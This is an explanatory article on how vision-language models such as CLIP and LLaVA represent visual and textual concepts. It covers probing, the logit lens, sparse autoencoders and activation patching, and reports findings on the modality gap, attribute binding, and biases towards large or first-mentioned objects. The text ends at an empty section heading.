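# How vision-language models organise and prioritise visual and textual concepts

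## The parts of a vision-language model and the methods used to look inside

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together. People use these models to caption photographs, search picture libraries with written descriptions, and ask questions about charts, documents and medical scans. The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes such a model as a function that takes an image and a piece of text and returns a sentence, a label or a score. In between, the network computes long lists of numbers, which researchers call activations or vectors. Some directions among these numbers correspond to properties that a person could name, such as "dog" or "red". Researchers call such properties concepts.

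Contrastive models score how well an image and a text match. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and OpenAI trained them jointly to produce similar vectors for an image and its caption. The score is the similarity between the image's vector and the text's. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) lists image search and zero-shot classification as typical uses. In zero-shot classification, a user writes candidate labels ("a photo of a strawberry", "a photo of a tomato") and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's, without training the model on those labels.

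Generative models produce text. Most of them connect a vision encoder, often CLIP's image encoder, to a large language model through a small module called the connector. The language model makes up nearly all of the system. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model that many interpretability studies use, it accounts for more than 95% of the parameters, according to *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024).

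### From an image to an answer

A user might give LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a strawberry recoloured blue and ask, "What colour is this strawberry?" According to Neo and colleagues, the software crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. The vision encoder then turns each patch into a vector. The encoder is a transformer, a network that moves information between positions using an operation called attention. In this encoder, every position can receive information from every other, so the vector for a patch on the strawberry's edge can also carry information from the leaf or the background.

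The connector then maps each of the 576 vectors into the format that the language model takes as input. The results are the visual tokens. They have the same length as the vectors that stand for words, but they do not correspond to words, and decoding them with the model's vocabulary at this stage gives nothing meaningful. The question goes through a separate lookup table, which supplies one vector for each word or word fragment. These are the query tokens. The language model receives both sets as one sequence, with the image first. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Inference Former*, give equations for the arrangement that come down to this:

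Z = [ f(E(I)), Eₜ(T) ]

p(next token) = softmax(W h)

Here, I is the image, E the vision encoder, f the connector, T the question, and Eₜ the lookup table. Z is the joined sequence, h is the vector the language model computes at the last position, and W is a matrix that converts h into one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Inside the language model, each layer updates the vector at each position by adding to it:

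h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

In this equation, a(l) is the output of the attention heads in layer l, and f(l) is the output of the MLP, a small feed-forward network. (The connector's f is a different function.) Because each layer adds to the vector, researchers call the running total the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

An attention head computes weights over positions, which sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. Each layer has many heads in parallel. The MLP works on each position separately, so only the heads move information from one position to another. In LLaVA's language model, a mask lets each position receive information only from itself and the positions before it. Since the image comes before the question, the visual tokens cannot take in anything from the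 question, and the strawberry's tokens are identical whether the user asks about its colour or its size.

The model predicts its answer from the last input token. For the answer to be "blue", information about colour must travel from the visual tokens to that last token, directly or through the query tokens. If "blue" has the highest logit, the model outputs it, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process for the next word.

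Not every model has this layout. The original LLaVA used a single linear map as its connector, and version 1.5 used a network with more than one layer. BLIP-2 has a Q-Former, a small transformer that condenses the encoder's output into a fixed number of vectors. Cross-attention designs such as DeepMind's Flamingo keep the image vectors out of the sequence and add attention layers through which the text positions draw on them, so the sequence contains no visual tokens to follow from layer to layer. Native multimodal models use one transformer trained on both modalities (kinds of input, here images and text) from the start. In early 2025, Lin and colleagues left unified models, which generate images as well as interpret them, out of their survey because they found no mechanistic studies of them. A few studies of native models have appeared since, but most findings still concern models with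 a connector.

### Finding out what an activation contains

Experiments on activations support claims of different strength. Information is present in an activation if an outside procedure can recover it. An activation is sufficient if inserting it changes the answer, and necessary if the model fails without it. It is used if the model relies on it in an ordinary run, without intervention. Papers in this field do not always distinguish these claims, which causes several apparent contradictions between papers.

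Researchers use probes to test whether a model's activations contain information about some property, such as the colour of an object. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict that property from the activations, for instance from the visual tokens at layer 10. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews what can go wrong. In its example, an accuracy of 87.8% means little without a comparison, because probes can extract a good deal of information even from a network with random weights. The probe may also have memorised its training data. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 to retrain the probe on randomised labels and subtract its new accuracy from the original, a difference they called selectivity. Linear probes tended to be more selective than non-linear ones, which often had high accuracy but low selectivity, and this is a good reason to prefer linear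 probes.

Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information it finds, because researchers train the probe separately and the test does not involve the model's own answer. Belinkov describes experiments in which the original model's training examples all had the same value for some property, so the property could not help with the task, yet probes still learned to predict it. ICLR Blogposts' *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* notes that when a probe fails, the property may be absent, or it may be present but too entangled for a simple classifier to detect.

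The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It applies the matrix W to an activation from an intermediate layer as though it were the last layer's output, which produces a ranking of words. If "blue" ranks near the top at the strawberry's visual tokens in layer 20, then colour is represented there in a form close to the one the model uses for output. The method assumes that intermediate layers represent words in roughly the same way as the last layer, which may not hold. Information can therefore be present even when the result is unreadable. For example, the connector's output decodes into nonsense, yet it contains everything the language model receives about the image. The tuned lens, introduced in 2023, applies a learned correction for each layer before decoding. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes newer related methods, including the J-Lens,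 which averages over many prompts and token positions to read concepts across contexts.

Both methods look for concepts that the researcher has chosen or that the vocabulary happens to contain. Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without such a list. They address superposition, the tendency of networks to pack many features into the same neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation z as a much longer list of feature strengths h, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs z from that list. Training minimises

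‖z − ẑ‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where ẑ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors in it, and the second penalises having many features active at once, with λ setting the balance. Ideally each feature then stands for one concept. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so the name is an interpretation and can be wrong. An active "strawberry" feature is evidence that the concept is present. To find out whether the feature matters, someone has to change it and see what happens to the answer.

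### Changing activations to test cause and effect

Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen token positions. An attention head computes its weights by applying a softmax to scores, so adding minus infinity to the score for one pair of positions sets that weight to zero, and the other weights grow so that they still sum to one. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) separately cut the links from visual tokens to the final token, from visual tokens to query tokens, and from query tokens to the final token. A collapse in accuracy shows that the link was necessary. When accuracy holds, the model can do the task without the link, but it may still use the link in ordinary runs and switch to a substitute only when the link is cut, as Salazar and colleagues found for some tasks.

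Like knockout, ablation tests necessity, but it removes an activation or a component's output instead of a link. The crude version sets the activation or output to zero. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) does this to attention heads and MLPs at the final token and reports the flip rate, the share of examples in which the model's answer changes. However, zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later layers may never receive it in practice. Neo and colleagues replace visual tokens with an average over 50,000 images, partly because visual tokens typically have a much larger norm than text tokens and zero would be far out of range.

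Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with one from another run of the same model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give a text example. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and records the output. The researcher then runs the second prompt again with one activation overwritten by its saved counterpart, and checks how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The source run supplies the activation, and the target run receives it.

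The blue strawberry gives a worked case. Lietzow and colleagues keep the image fixed and vary the question, asking either what colour the strawberry is here or what colour a strawberry usually is. They measure the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue". Suppose that in the target run, with the question about the usual colour, this difference is 2. In the source run, with the question about the strawberry in the picture, it is −2. Copying one head's output at the final token from source to target brings the target's difference down to −1. The restoration score is

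(patched − target) / (source − target) = (−1 − 2) / (−2 − 2) = 0.75

so the patch has moved the model three quarters of the way to the source run's preference. In probabilities, "red" was about 7.4 times as likely as "blue" before the patch, and afterwards "blue" is about 2.7 times as likely as "red". A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. A negative score means that the patch pushed the answer the other way.

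Salazar and colleagues compute the score differently, using the probability of the source run's answer in place of the logit difference and clipping the result to between 0 and 1. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit differences because a measure based on probability can overlook components that work against the correct answer. Clipping also hides negative effects. The choice of measure can matter a great deal, so scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. In one of Salazar and colleagues' tests on pictures of simple shapes, the model ranked the correct position first among the four permitted answers every time, but the restoration score was only 0.08. The model gave a higher probability to "center", which was not a permitted answer, and so the correct word had a low probability.

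### What a patch can establish

A patching result concerns only the difference between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a sentence about the Colosseum. Patching from the same sentence in Italian locates where the model represents the language, while patching from a sentence about the Louvre locates where it represents the landmark. In vision-language models, changing the image and changing the question are therefore different experiments, and the results of one cannot replace the results of the other. Lietzow and colleagues change the question and find components that select between the image and knowledge stored in the language model's weights. Salazar and colleagues mostly change the image and find where visual information travels.

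How researchers make the second input also matters. Adding random noise is convenient, but Zhang and Nanda found that in one factual-recall task it gave peak effects two to five times as high as swapping in a similar subject. They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal operation, and they recommend swaps instead. The equivalent for images is a pair of pictures that differ in one concept, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other.

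The direction of patching also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching from a corrupted run into a clean one tests whether it is necessary. A component can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose an answer requires both component A and component B. Restoring A alone does not restore the answer, because B is still corrupted, so the sufficiency test misses A but the necessity test would find it. If either component is enough, restoring A brings the answer back, but corrupting A does no harm because B still works, so the necessity test misses A.

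Showing that a model ordinarily uses an activation is harder than showing either of these. Salazar and colleagues argue for patching between two valid images, because the unpatched parts of the target run still carry evidence for the original answer. If the patch changes the answer despite that evidence, this suggests that the model normally relies on the patched position. When they replace the target image with noise, there is no competing evidence, so a successful patch shows only that the inserted activations are sufficient. This distinction seems right, but every patch creates a mixture of two runs that would not occur by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, warns that the inserted value may be incompatible with its new surroundings. For a circuit, meaning a set of components that together account for most of a model's behaviour on a task, the book calls for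 several kinds of evidence together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effects hold on new examples.

All of these methods require access to a model's activations, and knockout, ablation and patching also require the ability to change them during a run. Lietzow and colleagues read and change activations in models of 3 to 10 billion parameters using NNsight, a software library. Neither is possible through a commercial service that returns only text. Developers can examine their own systems, but outside researchers can produce and check internal evidence only for models with downloadable weights. It is uncertain how far that evidence applies to the larger closed models that most people use.

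## How contrastive encoders arrange images and text in one space

Many generative models reuse CLIP's image encoder, so its contrastive training affects what their language models receive. CLIP condenses a whole image into one vector and a whole caption into another with the same number of dimensions, then scales both to length one. Their similarity is their dot product, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

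### What the training objective rewards

In each training step, the model receives a batch of N images with their N captions and has to pick the right caption for every image. With xᵢ as the vector of image i and yⱼ as the vector of caption j, the loss for image i is

Lᵢ = −log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ / τ) ]

The fraction in brackets is the probability the model gives the correct caption. A second loss does the same from captions to images, and training minimises the average of the two. The temperature τ sets how strongly a difference in similarity affects these probabilities. CLIP learns τ during training. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) reports that it starts at 0.07 and ends near 0.01.

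Suppose a batch has only two pairs, a dog photograph and a cat photograph with their captions. The dog photograph has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the cat's. At a temperature of 0.07, the probability of the correct caption is

exp(0.3/0.07) / [ exp(0.3/0.07) + exp(0.1/0.07) ] = 1 / [ 1 + exp(−0.2/0.07) ] ≈ 0.95

The loss is about 0.06, close to its minimum of zero, although the photograph and its caption are 73 degrees apart. Only the difference of 0.2 between the two similarities affects the probability, so similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 would give the same result, as would −0.1 and −0.3.

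CLIP's training batches contained 32,768 image-text pairs, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced the model. If the correct caption in such a batch had a similarity of 0.3 and every wrong one had 0.1, the correct caption would get a probability of about 0.05% at a temperature of 0.07, but more than 99.9% at 0.01. At a low temperature, small differences in similarity are therefore enough to pick one caption out of thousands, so matching image and text vectors don't have to be close together.

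This allows images and text to occupy separate regions. Suppose every image vector has a component of +0.41 along some direction and every text vector has −0.41 along the same direction. These components lower all image-text similarities by 0.17, which cancels out in the loss. Because the vectors have length one, the rest of each vector has to shrink slightly, which reduces the differences between similarities by 17%. Lowering the temperature by 17% offsets this exactly. The average image vector and the average text vector would then be at least 0.82 apart, with no increase in the loss.

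### The modality gap and multimodal neurons

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured a distance of 0.82 between CLIP's average image vector and its average caption vector. They used 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several human-written captions each. On a two-dimensional map, the images and captions formed two clusters that did not overlap. Liang and colleagues called this separation the modality gap.

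They traced the gap partly to the state of the encoders before training. A network with random weights maps very different inputs to vectors that point in nearly the same direction, so the two encoders' vectors start out in separate narrow cones. In one randomly initialised image network, the average cosine similarity between inputs was 0.99. Training keeps the cones apart. At CLIP's final temperature, shifting the two groups of vectors towards each other raised the loss. When they trained a model from scratch with almost no gap at the start (0.04), it ended with a gap of 0.75, compared with 1.30 for a model that started with the usual gap.

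Later work attributes more of the gap to the contrastive loss. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the gap persists in an idealised setting without the causes proposed earlier, and suggests calling it the "contrastive gap". Mager and colleagues used no text. They trained two image encoders with identical starting weights on randomly altered copies of the same handwritten digits, so any gap had to come from training. At a temperature of 0.01, a linear probe always identified which encoder had produced a vector, and the two encoders' average vectors were 0.75 apart. Above about 0.09, the gap almost disappeared.

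Mager and colleagues explain this through the examples the model gets wrong. Suppose the right caption has a similarity of 0.25 and a wrong one has 0.30. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss is about 5. If training cannot correct the order, it can still reduce the loss to about 1 by bringing the similarities within 0.005 of each other. This packs the captions into a tight cluster at a distance from the image. The explanation is consistent with a simulation by Liang and colleagues, in which a gap no longer lowered the loss once they removed the mismatched pairs.

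The cause of the modality gap is still disputed. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) also saw a gap develop when training started without one, but they attribute it mainly to captions that leave out most of what an image contains. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including insufficient training.

The size of the gap is a poor predictor of how well a model matches images with text. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with a loss that also counts some vectors of the same modality as wrong answers. This produced a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary loss, but both models ranked the right caption first for 75.8% of images. Raising the temperature to 0.7 closed the gap almost completely, but the right caption then came first for 49.7% of images. Across 98 models, Schrodi and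 colleagues found that models with larger gaps performed slightly better. This is probably because factors such as model size affect both the gap and performance, since the relationship reversed when the researchers controlled for those factors.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes single neurons in CLIP that respond to the same concept in a photograph, a drawing or a written word. The best-known example responds to both pictures of Spider-Man and the word "spider". Bau Lab's course notes, *Neuron Interpretation*, place it in the last layer of one of CLIP's image encoders. They compare it to a neuron in the hippocampus, described by Quiroga and colleagues in 2005, that fired for pictures of Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Because the Spider-Man neuron is in the image encoder, it receives the word as a picture of lettering. It therefore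 shows that the image encoder connects different ways of depicting a concept, but not that the text encoder represents the concept in the same way.

### Ranking the concepts in the shared space

Answering that question requires comparing the concepts in image vectors with those in text vectors. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, using sparse autoencoders on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. SigLIP and SigLIP2 come from Google, and their contrastive loss is calculated separately for each image-text pair. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe AIMv2 as autoregressive, meaning it learns by predicting the next piece of its input.

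They ran COCO through each model, collected 600,000 vectors and trained the autoencoders on them, treating each learned direction as a concept. They used BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep the highest-scoring features in each batch and set all others to zero, instead of penalising active features. For the same number of active features, BatchTopK gave slightly better reconstructions than the other four methods they compared.

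To rank the concepts, Papadimitriou and colleagues define the energy of a concept as its average strength over the dataset:

energy(i) = E[zᵢ]

Here zᵢ is the strength of concept i in one input, and is zero when the concept is inactive. Of 4,096 concepts, the top 512 carried about 99% of the total energy, so a concept in this group had on average about 700 times as much energy as one outside it. Typical high-energy concepts were "red" and "two women", while "yaks" and "Valentine's Day hearts" were among the low-energy ones.

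A concept that is rare in COCO will have little energy even if the model encodes it clearly, so a low rank for yaks does not mean that the model represents them poorly. Energy also measures only a concept's contribution to the autoencoder's reconstruction, which may differ from its effect on the choice of caption.

The ranking helps to decide which concepts to trust. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP2 vectors, changing only the random seed. For any two autoencoders, they paired the directions one to one to give the highest total similarity, then averaged the similarity across pairs. This average, which they call stability, is 1 if both autoencoders found the same directions. It was 0.16 for all 4,096 concepts and 0.92 for the 512 with the most energy in each run. Someone who finds a yak concept in one autoencoder should therefore not expect to find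 it in another, and a concept's absence from one list is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Varying the training data from five images per caption to five captions per image changed how many image and text concepts the autoencoder found, but the high-energy concepts stayed in similar places on two-dimensional maps. The stability figures are for SigLIP2 only.

### How single-modality concepts link images to text

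The modality score measures whether a concept occurs in images, in text or in both. If Iᵢ is the average strength of concept i over images and Tᵢ its average strength over captions, then

modality score(i) = Iᵢ / (Iᵢ + Tᵢ)

A concept with an average strength of 0.06 over images and 0.002 over captions scores 0.06 / 0.062, or about 0.97, so it is almost purely an image concept. A score near 0 indicates a text concept, and 0.5 means the concept is equally strong in both.

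In all four models most scores were close to 0 or 1, and almost all the energy belonged to concepts of a single modality. But a second test by Papadimitriou and colleagues suggests that the image and text concepts are related, which would help explain the models' success at matching images with text. They used each concept's direction as a classifier, measuring how far every vector extends along it and checking how well this separates images from captions. An accuracy of 1 means that the direction encodes modality, while 0.5 means that it is at right angles to modality and presumably encodes something else. Many concepts came close to 0.5, even though they were active for only one modality.

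The cutoff in the autoencoder can produce this combination. Suppose a photograph of a banana gives the banana concept a score of 0.50 before the cutoff is applied, while its caption gives 0.42. If the cutoff is 0.45, the concept will be active for the photograph and zero for the caption, although both vectors contain nearly the same amount of it. Papadimitriou and colleagues call this the projection effect. Whether a concept is active for only one modality therefore depends partly on the autoencoder, and the models themselves may separate images and text less sharply than the modality scores suggest.

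However, the nearly orthogonal directions were especially common among the low-energy concepts, which change from seed to seed. High-energy concepts often separated images from captions almost perfectly, particularly in CLIP and AIMv2. Some of the energy went to concepts less aligned with modality, so the finding does not depend entirely on unstable concepts, but it is weaker than the count of concepts alone suggests.

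Concepts that really are confined to one modality can still connect an image to its caption. Write the image vector as a sum of concept directions dᵢ with strengths zᵢ, and the caption vector as a sum of directions dⱼ with strengths wⱼ. Their similarity is then approximately

x·y ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ wⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)

Every pair of an image concept and a text concept contributes to this sum if both are active and their directions are not at right angles, even if the two concepts are different. Suppose a beach photograph activates an image-only surfboard concept at 0.8, its caption activates a text-only surfing concept at 0.7, and the two directions have a similarity of 0.5. Together they add 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28 to the score, close to the 0.3 in the earlier dog example. The modality gap has little effect on how captions rank for an image, because the component shared by all images and the one shared by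 all captions change every caption's score by about the same amount.

The bridge score averages these contributions over matching images and captions:

bridge(i, j) = E[zᵢ wⱼ] × (dᵢ·dⱼ)

The first factor is large when the two concepts tend to be active together, and the second is large when their directions are similar. In CLIP, the text concept for "banana" had strong bridges to image concepts for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut into pieces. An image concept for surfboards was linked to a cluster of related descriptions. Other concepts with matching images and captions were about texture or style, such as "wooden" or "black and white".

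These examples make the account plausible, but they show only correlation. The score also uses only matching image-caption pairs, whereas the contrastive loss depends on how matching pairs score relative to mismatched ones. Two concepts that are active in almost every photograph and caption could have a high bridge score without helping the model choose between captions. Removing strongly bridged concept pairs and measuring the drop in retrieval accuracy would be a better test of their importance.

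### Which colour belongs to which object

A model can represent "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" and still fail to represent which object is red. Linking attributes to objects is called binding, and researchers compare a model that fails at it to a bag of words, which lists the contents of a scene without their relations. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but Not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes in the style of CLEVR, a dataset of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. For each image, CLIP had to choose between a correct caption, such as "red cube and blue sphere", and the same caption with the colours swapped. It chose correctly 56 to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

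They then examined each encoder separately. For every type of object, they trained one linear probe to predict its colour from the image vector and another to predict it from the caption vector. There were eight colours, and the test scenes contained pairs of coloured objects that had not occurred together in training. In scenes with two objects, the probes' accuracy was 0.96 on images and 1.00 on captions.

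Koishigarina and colleagues compare this with the 0.12 expected from random guessing. A stricter baseline is a probe that detects both colours in a scene perfectly but not which object has which. It would have to guess which colour belonged to the cube, and would score about 0.56. The image result is far above that. As another control, they trained encoders to recognise the colours in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for captions. The caption score is rather high for a control, so the evidence from images is more convincing than that from text.

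In a separate series with two to ten objects per scene, accuracy on images fell gradually from about 0.9 to about 0.6, while accuracy on captions stayed above 0.8. Crowded scenes are also harder to get right because they may contain several cubes, and a prediction counts as correct only if it includes all their colours. In another experiment, a linear classifier had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so it had to use the combination of colour and shape. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the image, but CLIP did no better than chance when choosing between two captions for the same scenes.

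If both vectors contain the binding information, the comparison between them must be failing to use it. Koishigarina and colleagues found that the probes for images and for captions relied on largely different directions, with a cosine similarity of only 0.20 between their weights on CLEVR. Whatever part of the image vector encodes "red cube" as opposed to "blue cube" therefore adds little to its dot product with the caption. They then kept both encoders fixed and trained a single matrix A to transform the caption vectors, so that the score became x·(Ay). Their training data included captions with swapped attributes. The similarity between the probes' weights rose to 0.75, and CLIP could now usually tell the two captions apart:

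| Test images | Original matching | Image probe | Caption probe | Matching with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The two PUG datasets show pairs of animals in unusual colours or textures. In PUG:SPAR, an animal's colour depends on whether it stands on the left or the right, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. Koishigarina and colleagues built PUG:SPARE without this pattern, and the results hardly changed.

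They suspect that CLIP's training never required the two encoders to encode binding in the same way. The loss only requires an image's caption to score higher than the other captions in its batch. A web caption about a red cube and a blue sphere will rarely share a batch with one about a blue cube and a red sphere, so the right words are enough to identify it. One of their comparisons supports this. On a test of relations between objects in real photographs, the original CLIP scored 0.63. It scored 0.82 with a matrix trained on COCO captions and their shuffled versions, but only 0.59 with a matrix trained on the ordinary captions alone.

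The COCO-trained matrix reduced CLIP's accuracy at naming the main object in ImageNet photographs from 0.56 to 0.46. All the CLEVR results above come from probes and matrices that had seen every combination of colour and shape during training, though not every pair of combinations. On an older version of the test by Lewis and colleagues, in which some combinations such as "brown cube" never appear in training, matching with A was correct only 1.29% of the time. CLIP's vectors may therefore represent "brown cube" almost as a separate concept, which a linear map has to learn individually, rather than through a general link between colour and shape.

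Generative models do not compare an image vector with a caption vector, so they could in principle avoid CLIP's matching failure. But in 2024, Campbell and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, which uses one of the CLIP image encoders in these tests, did poorly at finding the odd object. The image encoder is unlikely to be the only cause, because a linear classifier did well with its output. However, the classifier used CLIP's single vector for the whole image, while LLaVA's language model receives one vector per patch, after the connector has transformed it.

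## Which objects and words the encoders favour

CLIP encodes an image as a single vector, and it rarely gives equal weight to a dog and a bicycle in the same photograph. It also rarely weights them equally in a caption that mentions both. These weights affect how images and captions match, because cosine similarity depends on the proportions of the concepts as well as on which ones are present.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "dog" and "bicycle" are directions at right angles, and a photograph's vector is (0.8, 0.6), with the dog weight first. A caption with the same weights has a similarity of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.00. Suppose the caption instead mentions the bicycle first, and the text encoder gives more weight to whatever comes first. The caption's vector becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the similarity falls to 0.96. At CLIP's final temperature of about 0.01, the first caption would get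 about 55 times the probability of the second. A wrong caption with a similarity of 0.98 would rank below the first but above the second, so changing only the order in which a caption mentions the objects can change which caption is matched to the photograph.

### Large objects and first-mentioned objects

Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, tested for such unequal weights with their own dataset, ComCO. They rendered about 190,000 images with 3D software, which let them control the size of each object. Each image shows two to five objects from a set of 72, including toasters, cars and hats, and its caption is just a list of those objects joined by "and".

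In the retrieval test for images, each scene had four objects, one larger than the others. Abbasi and colleagues compared the vector of the whole scene with the vectors of pictures of single objects and recorded which was closest. If the encoder weighted the objects equally, each would be closest 25% of the time. Across seven models, the large object was closest 60 to 87% of the time. These figures may rest on few cases, because the four percentages for OpenAI's CLIP (65.2, 17.4, 8.7 and 8.7) are what 15, 4, 2 and 2 matches out of 23 would give.

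The classification test gives firmer evidence. Abbasi and colleagues trained one simple classifier to identify the large object from the scene's vector and another to identify the small one. In scenes with two objects, accuracy was at least 99.6% for the large object but only 26 to 42% for the small one. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time, so the vector still contains some information about the small object. The preference was weaker in real photographs from COCO, where the largest of four objects was the closest match 37 to 44% of the time.

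For text, they compared the vector of a caption listing four objects with the vectors of single-object captions. They also trained a classifier for each position in the list. These are the results for a CLIP model trained on LAION, a public collection of more than two billion web images with captions:

| Position in the caption | Closest match | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 64% | 99% |
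| Second | 22% | 32% |
| Third | 11% | 21% |
| Fourth | 4% | 48% |

The two columns differ for the fourth and last object, which a classifier could name almost half the time but which was rarely the closest match. The caption's vector therefore contains information about this object that has little effect on similarity. In the same way, CLIP's vectors contain information about which colour belongs to which object, but the matching score does not use it.

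Some models do not keep their preference for the first object when a longer template adds a flattering description to each object. When Abbasi and colleagues repeated the test with this template, using simple shapes as the objects, the larger of two OpenAI models matched the first of four objects in only 16% of cases and the second in 33%. They nevertheless conclude that the pattern stays the same with the longer template.

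Abbasi and colleagues tested how these preferences affect matching by asking models to choose between a correct caption and one naming an object that was not in the picture. In one example, the picture shows a large toaster, a car and a hat. OpenAI's CLIP was right 99.6% of the time when choosing between captions such as "a toaster and a car and a hat" and "a truck and a car and a hat". Its accuracy fell to 52.2%, about the same as guessing, when the choice was between captions such as "a car and a hat and a toaster" and "a toaster and a car and a truck". The wrong caption also changed in this harder version, where it begins with the large object and has its error at the end, so the drop is not purely an effect of word order. However, encoding each object's name separately and combining the vectors raised accuracy in the harder version to 88.6%, which suggests that order caused most of the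 difficulty.

Image generators that use CLIP's text encoder show a similar pattern. Abbasi and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a thousand prompts that each named four objects, then ran an object detector on the images. The detector found the first-named object in 57.7% of the images and the fourth in 35.4%.

### Why the beginning of a caption counts more

Image encoders favour large objects because those objects cover more patches of the image. In many CLIP models, the image's vector comes from the class token, an extra position that gathers information from all the patches through attention. In 8,000 ComCO images with one large and two small objects, Abbasi and colleagues found that the class token gave the large object more attention.

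The text encoder may have acquired its preference for the first object mentioned from the image encoder. If people usually mention large objects first, and image vectors give large objects more weight, a text encoder can match those vectors better by giving more weight to what comes first. In a sample of 200,000 LAION pairs, the largest object tended to appear early in the caption. The preference for the first object also grew as a LAION-trained model went from 2 to 10 billion training examples. Sentence-BERT and SimCSE, two text-only encoders, did not share this preference. Their closest match was most often the last of four objects.

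All this fits the explanation, but a preference that grows during training could have other causes, and the models compared also differ in many other ways. Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, changed the order of the training text directly. They used Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on captions of several sentences. To separate position from content, they divided each test caption into six segments, replaced all but one with padding, and moved that segment through all six positions.

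Every segment worked best at the beginning. The right image came first in 58.1% of searches when the opening segment was in its usual place, but in only 27.8% when it was at the end. Wu and Albreiki then trained another Long-CLIP on captions with their sentences in random order. This model still favoured the beginning, but moving the opening segment to the end reduced the success rate by 19.9 percentage points instead of 30.3. The order of the training text therefore explains part of the preference. Some of the rest may come from CLIP's original training, which the shuffling did not affect.

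The way a model encodes position also seems to matter. TULIP, a long-caption model that encodes the relative positions of words, fell from 66% to 6.5% when Wu and Albreiki moved the first segment by two places. Long-CLIP, which has a learned vector for each position, fell from 58.2% to 48.5%. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison is only suggestive. The preference may not have to come from the image encoder, or need images at all. Wu and Albreiki cite a 2024 study by Coelho and colleagues in which text-only retrieval models came to favour the beginning of documents after contrastive training.

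Long captions usually open with a sentence that summarises the image, which can also teach a model to neglect later text. In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of this sentence using DOCCI, a set of photographs with detailed descriptions. Swapping the first and fourth sentences reduced Long-CLIP's retrieval accuracy by 9.7 points, although the caption contained the same words. Removing the first sentence reduced it by 17.1 points, but this also removed information. Adding the rest of the caption to the summary slightly lowered the average similarity between image and text, from 0.320 to 0.308, even though the added details were correct.

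Models trained mostly on single sentences have the same weakness. Lavoie and colleagues put one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of two-sentence captions. Retrieval got worse in all four models they tested, with the largest drops in SigLIP and SigLIP2. Swapping the two sentences, without padding, lowered SigLIP2's score by 8.5 points.

They then fine-tuned CLIP on additional captions that left out the summary, put the other sentences in random order and started at varying positions. Afterwards, swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered the score by 3.5 points instead of 9.7. When SigLIP and SigLIP2 were fine-tuned this way, the swap still lowered their scores by more than 6 points. This is good evidence that the training captions contribute to the preference and that brief fine-tuning removes only part of it.

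### The centre and the edges of the image

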